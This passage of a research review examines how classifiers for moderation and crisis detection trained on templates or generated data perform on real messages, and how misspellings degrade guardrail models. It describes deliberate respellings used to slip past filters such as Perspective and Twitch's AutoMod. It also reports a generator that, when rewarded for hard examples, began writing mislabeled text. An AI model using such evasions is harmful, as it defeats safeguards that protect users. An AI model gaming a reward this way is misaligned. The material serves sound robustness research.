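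In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared real user messages with simulated ones from the same point in a conversation. They hid the user's last message in 1,000 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5 to write the most likely one. GPT-5 Mini scored both versions from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how sparingly they gave information. Over the 998 usable pairs, real messages averaged 4.07 and simulated ones 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%. The widest gap, 1.56 points, was in how sparingly the messages gave information.

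The "user-likeness" scale defines a user as brief and casual, so a long, careful message from a real person scores as unlike a user. The comparison was meant to check that the judge could tell the two kinds of message apart. It is good evidence that the typical real message is terser than GPT-5's imitations, but weaker evidence about realism in general. In a separate test on generated requests, the judge's ratings also correlated less with people's ratings on informality (0.44) than on brevity (0.80).

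### How much of the gap is in the words

Simulated users can match real users on average but still differ in how their behaviour is distributed, so Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They compared 24 simulators with real users in 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including their requests, the background they gave and their style. The team sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the clusters.

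Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. These simulators were fairly good at making the right requests and giving the right background, but worse at matching users' style and mix of conversational moves, such as confirming, objecting or asking.

When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, the gap was small for every simulator. They regard this as an artefact of shared words and subject matter, which is reasonable because each simulator was given a goal taken from the matching real conversation. Raw text is a distraction in a study of behaviour, but it is what a classifier receives. Classifiers built on large pretrained models also start from numerical representations of meaning similar to the language-model ones used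 in the comparison, so the differences in wordiness and manners may harm their performance less than one would expect from the counts. However, two texts can be similar overall and still differ in the one phrase that decides the label.

### Longer messages in OpenAI's traffic

Markov and colleagues report that the text in OpenAI's 2022 traffic was usually much longer than the examples in public datasets, many of which came from Wikipedia or Twitter. They give no figures for length, but thought the difference was a likely reason why classifiers trained on those datasets did badly on the traffic. The studies of simulators, by contrast, give the impression that real messages are short.

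The traffic also contained few-shot prompts, in which the user gives several worked examples before the request. For example, someone building a forum filter might paste in five insults and five harmless comments, each with its label, and ask the model to label an eleventh. The prompt contains many insults, but the user isn't insulting anyone, and templates that insert a group's name into a fixed sentence produce nothing like it. These prompts were observed before ChatGPT was released, and few-shot prompting is mainly used by developers, so they may be a smaller share of what people send to chatbots now.

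### Real and generated crisis conversations

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, made the comparison closest to crisis detection. They analysed 2,478 conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers support people by text message. All were about grief, and everyone seeking help had identified as Black or African American. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated artificial conversations for comparison, with either one model writing the whole exchange or two playing the texter and the volunteer. The models worked without any Crisis Text Line material.

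A small language model labeled each message with one of 37 emotions, which the team then grouped as negative, neutral or positive. After a negative message, a real texter's next one was negative 84.1% of the time and positive 14.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% and 10.3% for generated texters. Real texters moved in and out of hope more often. "Hopeless" was the most common label for their messages, at 25.0%, but "hopeful" was third, at 12.6%, and moving directly from hopeless to hopeful was among their ten most frequent transitions. No such recovery was in the top ten for generated texters.

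Real and simulated conversations differed more clearly in how distress changed from start to finish. The team sorted conversations into five patterns, such as early resolution, late recovery and distress that persists. Each pattern accounted for 19% to 22% of real conversations. When one model wrote the whole exchange, 34% showed a steady decline from high distress, compared with 19% of real ones. When two models took turns, 64% ended with high distress unresolved, partly because of the rule used to end the conversations.

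The difference of about five points in how often negative feeling persists is less reliable than it appears. The labelling model was given the five preceding messages for real conversations and ten for generated ones, and context strongly affects these labels. In another run on the real conversations, negative feeling persisted 68% of the time when the model was given each message alone and 85% when it was also given the preceding ones. The longer window could explain some or all of the gap. The subject matter could too, because the generated conversations also covered topics such as exam stress and trouble at work.

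The model's emotion labels are rough. With context, it chose the same emotion as human annotators for only 30% of 493 messages, though many of its mistakes confused similar emotions, such as hopelessness and worthlessness. It also misread some African American Language. For example, it labelled a message "hopeful" in which the texter described feeling alone, having to hide it from the children, and having only a son who understood.

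A person in crisis may thank the volunteer or sound hopeful for a message or two and then sink again. Generated conversations seem to contain fewer of these shifts. If the broad pattern holds, a classifier that reads whole conversations and is trained on generated ones has less chance to learn that a hopeful message does not end the risk.

The study reveals much less about how people word their distress. To protect the texters, Gong and colleagues paraphrased every real excerpt they printed. The generated excerpt, "i dont think itll get that bad", at least shows that a model can imitate the surface style of a text message. Emotion labels don't capture wording either, since a plain statement and a veiled one may both count as "hopeless". None of these comparisons measured how often people express suicidal thoughts indirectly or in slang such as "kms" and "unalive". Those are the expressions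 a developer's word list is most likely to lack.

### When a difference in the text becomes an error

Findings about simulated messages apply only partly to hand-written templates. Templates do not share the wordiness of simulated messages. HateCheck's cases average just under nine words, while the real users in Liu and colleagues' sample wrote about 21 words per turn and GPT-4o-mini, with the generic instruction, wrote about 60. Templates are also unlikely to be too polite, since a developer has no reason to add "thank you so much" to a threat. But they are probably even more uniform than simulated messages, because every sentence made from a pattern has the same structure. Apart from figures such as HateCheck's average length, these studies provide no counts for templates.

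Even a large difference between training and real messages does no harm unless the classifier relies on it, which depends on how the difference is divided between the classes. Suppose a developer takes harmless examples from GPT-4o, of which 1% are three words or shorter, and an equal number of crisis examples from templates, of which 10% are that short. A short message in the training data is then ten times as likely to be a crisis example as a harmless one. A classifier that used only this feature would give a short message a crisis probability of 10/11, or 91%. If 29% of harmless messages in real use are short, as among Zhou and colleagues' participants, their length would wrongly suggest a crisis.

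Now suppose that GPT-4o generates both classes and 1% of each is short. The training data is no more realistic and still contains few short messages, but shortness no longer predicts either label. Using a different artificial source for each class can therefore do more harm than using a single unrealistic source for both. A developer can check for this fault without any real messages by comparing the message lengths of the two classes before training.

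## Experiments that train on artificial data and test on real messages

To measure how many mistakes artificial training data causes, a researcher has to train one classifier on artificial text and an otherwise identical one on real messages, then test both on real messages that neither has seen. The classifier trained on real messages is needed because some messages are hard to classify whatever the training data, and mistakes that both classifiers make can't be attributed to the artificial data.

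Many of these experiments use the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A classifier with 25% precision and 80% sensitivity has an F1 of 0.38, well below their ordinary average, because F1 stays low when either figure is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with ten messages counts as much as one with ten thousand. F1 and macro F1 both depend on the chosen threshold, unlike AUPRC.

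### Hate-speech templates tested on tweets

The most direct test of hand-written templates is Luz de Araujo and Roth's study of HateCheck. They used two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of 24,783 tweets and one of 99,996, each with about 5% to 6% hateful tweets. They trained BERT on one collection, trained it further on half of HateCheck's 3,728 cases, and tested it on unseen tweets and unseen HateCheck cases. For comparison, they also trained BERT on the tweets alone and on HateCheck alone.

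Training on HateCheck raised accuracy even on functional tests and identity groups that were left out of the training data. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than 1 in 1,000. The training did not raise accuracy on whole families of tests that were left out.

Training on HateCheck improved the classifiers' scores on it but made them worse at detecting hate speech in real tweets. Before this training, macro F1 was about 70% for the classifier trained on the smaller collection and 72% for the other, each tested on tweets from its own collection. After it, both classifiers scored lower on both collections, and all four drops were statistically significant.

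Their increased tendency to predict hate is more likely to come from the content of HateCheck's cases than from the high proportion that are hateful (about 69%), because Luz de Araujo and Roth gave errors on the rarer class more weight during training, so that the two classes counted equally. As an example of that content, every threat in HateCheck is hateful. For one harmless tweet, in which the writer boasts of being able to shoot someone through the heart, the predicted probability of being harmless fell from 98% to less than 1%.

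Some of what the classifiers learned was useful. For one hateful tweet about men, the predicted probability that it was hateful rose from 21% to 98%, although men are not among HateCheck's seven groups. Luz de Araujo and Roth chose their example tweets from those whose scores had changed most, so the examples show that such changes can happen but not how often they do.

The classifier trained only on HateCheck comes closest to one trained on templates alone. It did far worse on tweets than the classifiers that were trained on tweets first, but part of that gap has causes other than the use of templates. It had fewer than 1,900 training examples, while the others had about 20,000 or 80,000 tweets. The labelling rules also differed, and even a classifier trained on one collection of tweets lost accuracy on the other. The experiment shows that these templates could not replace labelled tweets,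 but not how much of the shortfall came from using templates.

### The same method on other tasks

In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the work to three tasks outside moderation: judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and finding a question's answer in a Wikipedia passage. Each task has a suite of functional tests that includes both filled-in templates and ordinary text with small changes, such as typing errors. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on ordinary text.

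| Training data | Film reviews | Question pairs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 91.74 | 91.28 | 84.58 |
| Ordinary text, then test-suite cases | 82.34 | 89.36 | 3.82 |
| Both mixed from the start | 91.28 | 91.87 | 85.45 |
| Ordinary text, then a mixture | 90.83 | 91.79 | 83.41 |

Further training on the suites alone harmed performance on every task, and mixing in ordinary text prevented most of the harm. Performance on reading comprehension collapsed because some of that suite's cases check only that the answer stays the same when the question gains a typing error. A model that always gives the same useless answer passes all of those cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth inspected the output and found models that answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing.

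These models did this only on the altered passages and on ordinary text. They scored nearly perfectly on the templates, which had definite right answers. They had learned to tell the templates from the Wikipedia passages and to treat the two differently. The training objective was more at fault than the templates, but a developer who looked only at the template scores would have had no warning of the problem.

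Templates caused a different problem in the question pairs. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. The suite tests each kind of relation separately, using almost identical templates with opposite labels. Models trained on one kind generalised very poorly to the other, because they could apply the learned label to any pair with that structure. Models trained on neither kind did better. A crisis classifier could fail in the same way if its developer wrote "I can't do this anymore" as a template for despair and never wrote a harmless version about a gym membership.

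Mixing did not reliably teach the models anything beyond the tests they had seen. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training order and method, and scored each on ordinary text and on families of tests left out of its training. Compared with training on ordinary text alone, 20 combinations improved the combined score for film reviews, 7 improved it for question pairs and none improved it for reading comprehension. The researchers do not recommend training on such test suites with current methods.

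Freezing the model after its training on ordinary text, and letting the test-suite cases change only the final layer, kept reading accuracy at 84.05%. Without that earlier training, a frozen BERT with a new final layer reached only 16.58%, even though its examples included ordinary text. An activation probe also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so training the probe on templates cannot damage what the model has already learned. The probe still depends on the model's internal states containing the information the task needs. BERT is tiny by current standards, so a probe on a recent model has a better starting point.

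### Templates and real messages at OpenAI

Tweets are only a stand-in for the messages people send to a chatbot or a writing tool. Markov and colleagues trained OpenAI's moderation classifier on three datasets, each containing the one before, and tested it on messages from the company's own traffic. The smallest dataset had about 90,000 public texts from academic datasets and web pages. The next added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the largest added 60,000 labelled messages from the traffic. The scores are AUPRC, averaged over three runs.

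| Category | Public texts | Plus synthetic examples | Plus real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | .698 | .726 | .943 |
| Hate | .417 | .551 | .843 |
| Violence | .490 | .532 | .640 |
| Harassment | .258 | .326 | .453 |
| Self-harm | .063 | .086 | .621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | .592 | .779 | .911 |
| Threatening hate | .393 | .570 | .851 |
| Graphic violence | .165 | .093 | .443 |

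The hate scores are the fairest comparison between templates and real messages. Markov and colleagues attribute the rise from .417 to .551 to the "[subject] is selfish" templates. This is good evidence that well-designed templates can improve results on real messages. Adding real messages then raised the score by another .292, more than twice the gain from the templates, although there were fewer real messages than templated ones. Additions to a training set usually help less as the score rises, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of the real messages, which were added last.

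The small rise in the self-harm score, from .063 to .086, is little evidence of how self-harm templates would have performed, because the paper describes the synthetic examples as hate templates. The scores do show that public data left the classifier very weak at finding self-harm in real traffic, and that labelled messages from that traffic made it far better.

The scores for the rarest categories are also less certain than their three decimal places suggest. In a random sample of the traffic, 0.09% of messages concerned self-harm. At that rate, a validation set of 5,500 messages, the size Markov and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper, would contain about five such messages. If they drew the validation set at random, a difference of .023 is meaningless with so few examples. With the synthetic examples, the score for sexual content involving minors rose from .592 to .779, while the score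 for graphic violence fell by almost half. Hate templates do not explain that rise, so either the synthetic set also held other material or the scores for rare categories are unstable. The gain from real messages is much harder to dismiss, because it appears in all eight categories.

### Using real traffic without labelling all of it

Labelled messages are expensive, so Markov and colleagues also looked for ways to use the rest of the traffic. Domain-adversarial training needs real messages but no labels for them. It adds a component called a domain critic to the classifier. The critic gives each text a score based on the classifier's internal features, and learns to make its average score for the labelled training texts as different as possible from its average for production messages. Meanwhile, the classifier learns features that keep those averages close together while still predicting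 the labels. It minimises

classification error + 0.01 × the largest gap that the critic can find

If the critic cannot separate the two sources, the classifier's features should carry less information about where a text came from. For example, if the classifier relied on the "#" sign in tweets, the critic could easily separate the sources, so training would penalize the classifier for using that sign.

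When the only labelled data were public texts, this method used 100,000 unlabelled production messages to raise the self-harm score from .063 to .281 and the graphic-violence score from .165 to .453. That is a large gain for a service that has traffic but no labels of its own. The gain shrank as labelled real messages became available. With all three kinds of training data, the self-harm score rose only from .621 to .632.

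For hate, the method raised the score from .417 to .491 when the model trained on public texts alone, but lowered it from .551 to .476 when the training set also included the templates. It also lowered the score slightly when the real messages were included. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model found no set of features that suited both the public and the production texts. That fits the proof that matching features can force errors when class frequencies differ, although the match was only partial because its weight was small (0.01). Templates may make the problem worse because they contain so many hateful sentences.

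Active learning instead spends the labelling budget on the most useful messages. OpenAI's current classifier scores a large random sample of traffic, and staff then label a mix of random messages, messages with high scores, and messages with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.

To test this, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran three rounds of active learning. In each round they trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production messages, and labelled about 2,000 of them to add to the training set. They then repeated the procedure with random selection. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the messages selected by active learning and 0.09% of those selected at random, or about 110 examples against 5 over the three rounds. Threatening hate, the rarest category, was 22 times as common in the active learning selection as in the random one. Active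 learning also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

Much of the value of the 60,000 labelled messages in the comparison of training sets probably comes from this kind of selection. At the rates above, 60,000 selected messages would include about 1,100 on self-harm, compared with 54 in a random sample of the same size.

But active learning can reproduce a weakness in the classifier it starts with. For example, a classifier trained on self-harm templates might give "I've found someone to take the cat" a score of 0.02. The message is neither high-scoring nor uncertain, so only the random part of the selection can find it. If 0.09% of messages are about self-harm, a labeller would read more than a thousand random messages to find each one, and the classifier would miss only some of the self-harm messages found this way.

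### Prompts that people typed to a chatbot

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark of messages to a chatbot, gives a similar result. It contains 10,166 opening messages that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks. Four of the researchers labelled the messages, except those that an automatic tool rated as very unlikely to be toxic. About 7% were toxic. The team then trained separate versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on half of the messages, on each of six older toxicity datasets, and on all six combined. They tested each version on human-labelled messages from the other half.

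| Training data | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 |
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

The classifier trained on the six datasets missed 63% of the toxic messages, and the one trained on ToxicChat missed 31%. A lower threshold would have helped the six-dataset classifier catch more toxic messages, but lowering the threshold usually reduces precision, and its precision was already well below the ToxicChat classifier's. The ToxicChat classifier was trained on only about 5,000 messages, of which roughly 360 were toxic.

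More data did not make up for the mismatch, since the combination did worse than two of the datasets it contained. The best of the six was ConvAbuse, which consists of conversations between people and AI systems. These are more like the test messages than social-media posts are, though ConvAbuse's F1 had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs.

This experiment did not test hand-written templates. Lin and colleagues describe earlier toxicity data as mainly social-media posts and text generated by language models, although ConvAbuse is neither. Templates might do even worse than social-media posts, which at least have wording that a real person chose. ToxicChat's own training half also did better partly because both halves came from the same users in the same fortnight and were labelled by the same people.

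The results for OpenAI's moderation service suggest that a classifier does better on the service and labelling policy it was trained for, and that training on real messages does not guarantee good results elsewhere. OpenAI's training data included real traffic, yet the classifier caught only 11.7% of ToxicChat's toxic messages, with a precision of 84.3%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from a cautious threshold and different definitions of a violation. Lin and colleagues labelled offensive content in general, whereas OpenAI's classifier detects a specific list of categories that does not include "toxic".

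### The case for synthetic training data

Training on artificial data has produced better results than these, usually when language models generated the text. Mazza and Levi trained models for four tasks using only generated examples, 1,000 per task. Two tasks involved rules for customer-service chatbots, about repeated messages and employees' locations. The others were checking whether an AI agent's plan followed its instructions and detecting health advice. On human-curated test sets, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano reached accuracies of 87% to 96%. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 52% to 80%, and much larger models given only a prompt did no better than the fine-tuned model on any task.

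Label quality seems to have been crucial. When Mazza and Levi skipped the debate in which language-model judges check each example, accuracy on a human-curated test fell from 85% to 58%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing on test sets balanced between two labels.

The fine-tuned model scored lower on the human-curated tests than on the generated ones in three of the four tasks. For health advice, it scored 89% on the human-curated test and 99% on the generated one. GPT-4.1, which had none of the synthetic training, showed the same pattern, with 85% and 97%, so the gap may come from harder human-curated examples rather than from the synthetic training.

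The test data was "human-curated", but that does not mean users wrote it. The customer-service dialogues came from an existing benchmark, with additions that people had labelled. An annotator made the faulty plans by deliberately introducing errors into generated ones. The health test used passages from a research dataset. None of the four tasks covers hate, self-harm or crisis, and each test set has at most 200 examples. The study shows that generated data can teach a small model a well-defined rule, but it does not test whether such a model would recognise distress in a two-word message from a stranger.

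The Apple study *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) tested a small classifier on real prompts. The researchers trained it first on three existing datasets, including ToxicChat's training half, and then on 10,000 examples from a language model they had tuned to write difficult cases. After the second step, AUPRC on ToxicChat's test messages rose from .737 to .783, but F1 fell from .686 to .572.

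These results are compatible because AUPRC measures performance across all thresholds, while F1 measures it at only one. The generated examples may have improved the ranking but shifted the scores, making the threshold unsuitable. If so, choosing a new threshold on labelled real messages would recover the lost F1 and perhaps improve on it. A developer without such messages would have a classifier that ranked messages better but made worse decisions about which to flag. The classifier had already learned from ToxicChat's real prompts, so the study shows only what synthetic data adds to real data and doesn't test whether it can replace it.

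In one version of their method, Ilin and colleagues also rewarded the generator for writing examples that were hard for the classifier. The generator soon began writing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text, because mislabeled examples are the hardest to classify.

### How much synthetic data to mix in

If synthetic data works best alongside real data, a developer has to choose the proportions. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, tried several proportions for a classifier that sorts chat from the online game World of Tanks into six classes, from harmless to extremist. Players typed these messages to one another during games, so they are the kind a service moderating the game would have to classify. A language model wrote the synthetic examples by paraphrasing real messages from the rarer classes. An earlier attempt to generate messages from scratch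 had produced generic text without the players' slang.

Macro F1 on the test set was .597 with no paraphrases in the training data, .623 when paraphrases made up 5% of it, and .585 at 10%. Pulipaka concludes that 5% is the best share and that the useful range is narrow.

The evidence for such a precise optimum is weak. The four other shares tried, between 2% and 15%, gave scores between .46 and .55, all worse than using no paraphrases. Scores this erratic look more like chance than a smooth curve with a peak at 5%. The test set also contains only three extremist messages, and macro F1 gives that class a sixth of the weight. The final system found all three, with one false alarm. If it had missed one, the F1 for that class would have fallen from .857 to .667 and macro F1 by .032, more than the gain from adding the paraphrases.

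A developer also could not have found the 5% setting in the usual way, by comparing scores on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training), because the classifier with no paraphrases scored higher there (.655 against .627) and did worse only on the test set. The study does support the more modest conclusion that even paraphrases of real messages can easily make a classifier worse, so a developer should not assume that adding more of them will help.

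OpenAI's experience suggests that how synthetic examples are labelled may matter more than their share of the training data. Markov and colleagues improved their classifier by having GPT-3 write variations on known examples of rare content and having people label the results. They then generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled examples, and took each label from the prompt instead of from a person. Adding this larger set made the classifier worse. They point out that many studies favouring synthetic data start with only a handful of labelled examples, when even noisy additions can help. A newly launched service is in that position, but a year later, with thousands of labelled messages, it may do better without the same synthetic data.

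### From hate templates to crisis templates

None of these experiments trained a crisis classifier on hand-written templates and tested it on real messages. The closest evidence is the success of OpenAI's hate templates, but there is reason to expect less from crisis templates. The hate speech those templates cover combines a group with an insult, and a developer can fill slots with many of the common examples of both. People disclose suicidal thoughts without any such fixed structure, and may mention only that they are giving away their cat. A word list for [ACTION] covers explicit statements, which a large pretrained model is most likely to recognise already.

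Templates might still help with false alarms. Phrases such as "this commute is killing me" and "I'm dying to see you" follow patterns that a developer can list, as OpenAI's team listed harmless objects to put beside the word "black". Pairing these phrases with literal statements of the same form could teach a classifier that the word "dying" alone doesn't indicate a crisis. A service could test both ideas largely by repeating OpenAI's comparison of training sets, using crisis templates instead of hate templates, if it had enough labelled crisis messages to measure the difference.

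## Tests with misspelled and very short messages

A developer can measure how much a classifier depends on correct spelling by giving it each message twice, once spelled correctly and once misspelled. If both versions mean the same thing, any change in the output comes from the spelling.

### How a paired test works

Suppose a developer runs 200 pairs of crisis messages through a classifier and gets these invented results.

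| | Misspelled version flagged | Misspelled version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct version flagged** | 140 | 24 |
| **Correct version not flagged** | 4 | 32 |

Sensitivity falls from 82% (164 of 200) to 72% (144 of 200). The verdict changed in 28 pairs, with 24 detections lost and 4 gained. If spelling made no difference, losses and gains would be about equal, and a split at least this uneven would come up less than once in 5,000 such tests.

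The test also needs pairs of harmless messages, because a classifier that flagged all misspelled text would look perfectly robust if tested only on crisis messages. Someone has to read the pairs too, because a typo can change a message's meaning. For example, one missed key turns "i cant cope" into "i can cope", which the classifier should label differently.

Misspelling matters because it changes the tokens that the classifier receives. Take "i want to hurt myself" and "i want to hrut mysefl", and a tokeniser that repeatedly takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining text. With an invented vocabulary, the two messages might become:

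- i / want / to / hurt / myself
- i / want / to / h / ru / t / my / se / fl

Suppose a linear probe gives "hurt" a score of +4, "myself" +2 and everything else 0. The correct version has five tokens, so its average is 6/5, or 1.2, which converts to a probability of 77%. The misspelled version has nine, so even if the fragments of the misspelled words still scored 6 points in total, the average would be 6/9 and the probability 66%. If they scored half that, the probability would be 58%. With a threshold of 70%, the probe would miss the misspelled message in both cases.

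Some typos don't split a word into more tokens. "i want to hut myself" still has five tokens, but "hurt" has become "hut", a word with an unrelated meaning.

### HateCheck's misspellings

Five of HateCheck's 29 functional tests contain hateful sentences with altered spelling. Röttger and colleagues ran them on two BERT models trained on labelled tweets and on two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases flagged as hateful. For comparison, the top row is a test with correctly spelled statements such as "I hate [IDENTITY]".

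| Spelling | BERT, model 1 | BERT, model 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces missing between words | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Spaces added within words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

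The top row is only a rough baseline, since the misspelled cases also include threats and other kinds of hate. But the drops for the BERT models and Perspective are too large and too regular for that to explain them fully. SiftNinja did slightly better on most kinds of misspelling than on the correct sentences, which isn't evidence of robustness because it caught so little hate in the correct sentences that its score could hardly fall.

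All the misspelled cases are hateful, so these results don't measure false alarms. They are also old, and Perspective has changed since. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) repeated some attacks that earlier researchers had published. Writing "idiot" with an extra "i" had once cut a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the misspelled comment scored 0.88. Another misspelling had once cut a score from 0.79 to 0.07, but in 2022 it left the score at 0.55. A service can correct its handling of known examples without becoming good at handling misspellings in general, so a classifier's results on a public test tend to look better the longer the test has been public.

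### Guardrail models on noisy Polish text

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test of the guardrail models that developers put around chatbots. Researchers at NASK, a Polish research institute, compiled 900 Polish texts, 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm and 200 safe ones, and used a script to make a noisy copy of each. The script applied between 1 and 20 random changes, including keyboard typos, missing accents, inserted or deleted letters, and the kinds of errors that occur when a printed page is scanned into text.

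The scores below are macro F1 for telling safe text from unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score .438.

| Classifier | Training for this task | Original text | Noisy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | PL-Guard | .927 | .913 |
| HerBERT | PL-Guard and translated data | .935 | .879 |
| Llama Guard 3 | None beyond its release | .840 | .753 |
| Llama Guard 3 | PL-Guard and translated data | .938 | .814 |
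| PolyGuard-Qwen | None beyond its release | .924 | .882 |
| WildGuard | None beyond its release | .766 | .675 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None, prompted | .826 | .792 |
| GPT-4.1 | None, prompted | .812 | .559 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | None, prompted | .690 | .703 |

A developer would have no reason to prefer HerBERT, a small Polish version of BERT, to the many times larger Llama Guard 3 on the original text, but HerBERT is clearly better on the noisy text. GPT-4.1's score fell the most, and it fell even further, from .827 to .506, when the prompt included definitions of the harms. This is some evidence against the idea that a large pretrained model can handle misspelling without further help, and that a prompted judge should be affected least.

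Krasnodębska and colleagues don't explain what went wrong with GPT-4.1. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model began to miss harmful text or to flag safe text. Each noisy copy is paired with its original, so counting how many verdicts changed from harmful to safe and how many changed from safe to harmful would answer this.

Noise hardly affected HerBERT when it was trained on about 6,500 hand-labelled Polish texts, and the loss of .014 could be chance with 900 items. Adding some 143,000 further examples, largely machine-translated, raised its score slightly on the original text and lowered it on the noisy text. Translation software spells everything correctly, so the extra data may have made the classifier rely more on exact spelling. Templates are spelled correctly too. But this explanation is a guess about one model, because no classifier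 here learned from templates and the extra data mostly helped the Llama models on noisy text as well.

The test imitates real users poorly in two ways. First, most of the texts are chatbot answers, which start out more polished than messages people type in a hurry. Second, the amount of noise doesn't depend on the length of the text. Ten changes barely affect a long answer but make a ten-word sentence hard to read. In one published example, four of the last five words are damaged, which is more errors than most users would leave in a message.

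### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod is the filter that the live-streaming site Twitch offers to people who run channels. Twitch doesn't disclose the filter's training data. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) treated AutoMod as a black box and tested it by sending messages to their own private channels.

They took 50 offensive words and phrases from social-media posts and had GPT-4o write seven sentences around each, one with the phrase intact and six with its spelling altered. AutoMod flagged every sentence with the intact phrase. It flagged 42% when the phrase had a misspelling that sounded the same, such as a doubled letter, and 22% when a stray space split a word. The rate was lower still for alterations that only someone trying to get past a filter would make.

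These aren't strict pairs, because GPT-4o wrote a new sentence each time. With 50 sentences per group, the true rate behind the 42% could reasonably be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Even 56% would be a large fall from 100%, and people often double a letter by accident.

AutoMod seems to react mainly to particular words, which makes its perfect score on intact phrases less impressive. In another part of the audit, Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful posts that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. With its filters at their highest setting, it also blocked 98.5% of sentences that used sensitive words in a friendly or educational way. A misspelling that hides the word therefore probably removes most of the information AutoMod relies on, though it still recognised nearly every altered form of a few very common slurs.

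The same could happen to a classifier trained on crisis templates. If its dangerous and ordinary training sentences differ only in the word list used for [ACTION], learning that list is enough to tell them apart.

### Typos that people make

PL-Guard's script picks letters more or less at random, but real typos follow patterns. People hit the key next to the one they wanted, or type two letters in the wrong order because one hand got ahead of the other. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates these patterns. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for the text's language, swaps two letters only when different hands type them, and chooses long words more often than short ones.

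Volunteers judged whether sentences containing typos looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors and 4.8 out of 15 with random errors. Language models also performed better on text with MulTypo's errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contains many real typos. If so, tests with random errors overstate how much ordinary typos reduce performance.

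Realistic typos still lowered scores on every kind of task across 18 open models. The task closest to moderation was judging whether one sentence follows from another, and there the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models hardly changed when one word in ten had a typo. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, their scores fell from over 50 to about 45. In some model families, larger models lost less. The average loss was 9.9% for the smallest of Google's Gemma models and 3.7% for the largest. None of the tasks involved harmful content or distress.

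NoisyHate uses real users' misspellings instead of imitations, but not in the messages where they originally appeared. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a news-comment platform, replaced one word in each with a respelling that people had used on social media, and kept the 1,339 that paid workers found convincing. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the respelled ones.

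Most of those respellings were deliberate, and the instructions to the workers gave "coll" for "cool" as an example to reject. The team also used a BERT model to find the words that most affected the classification and changed one of those, whereas an accidental typo can fall on any word. If a user mistypes one word in twenty, a nine-word message has a 37% chance of containing at least one typo, but only a 5% chance of having one in a particular decisive word. Accidental typos would therefore probably cause a smaller drop than the 14 points in NoisyHate.

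Nobody seems to have published a test of current guardrail models on accidental typos from real messages. A service could run one on its own traffic by having staff correct the spelling in a sample of labelled messages, then comparing the models' verdicts on the original and corrected versions.

### Short messages that cause false alarms

OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged the two-word phrases "black women." and "all immigrants.", which are extreme examples of messages with no context. Markov and colleagues thought the second error was possibly due to the training data, in which 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful.

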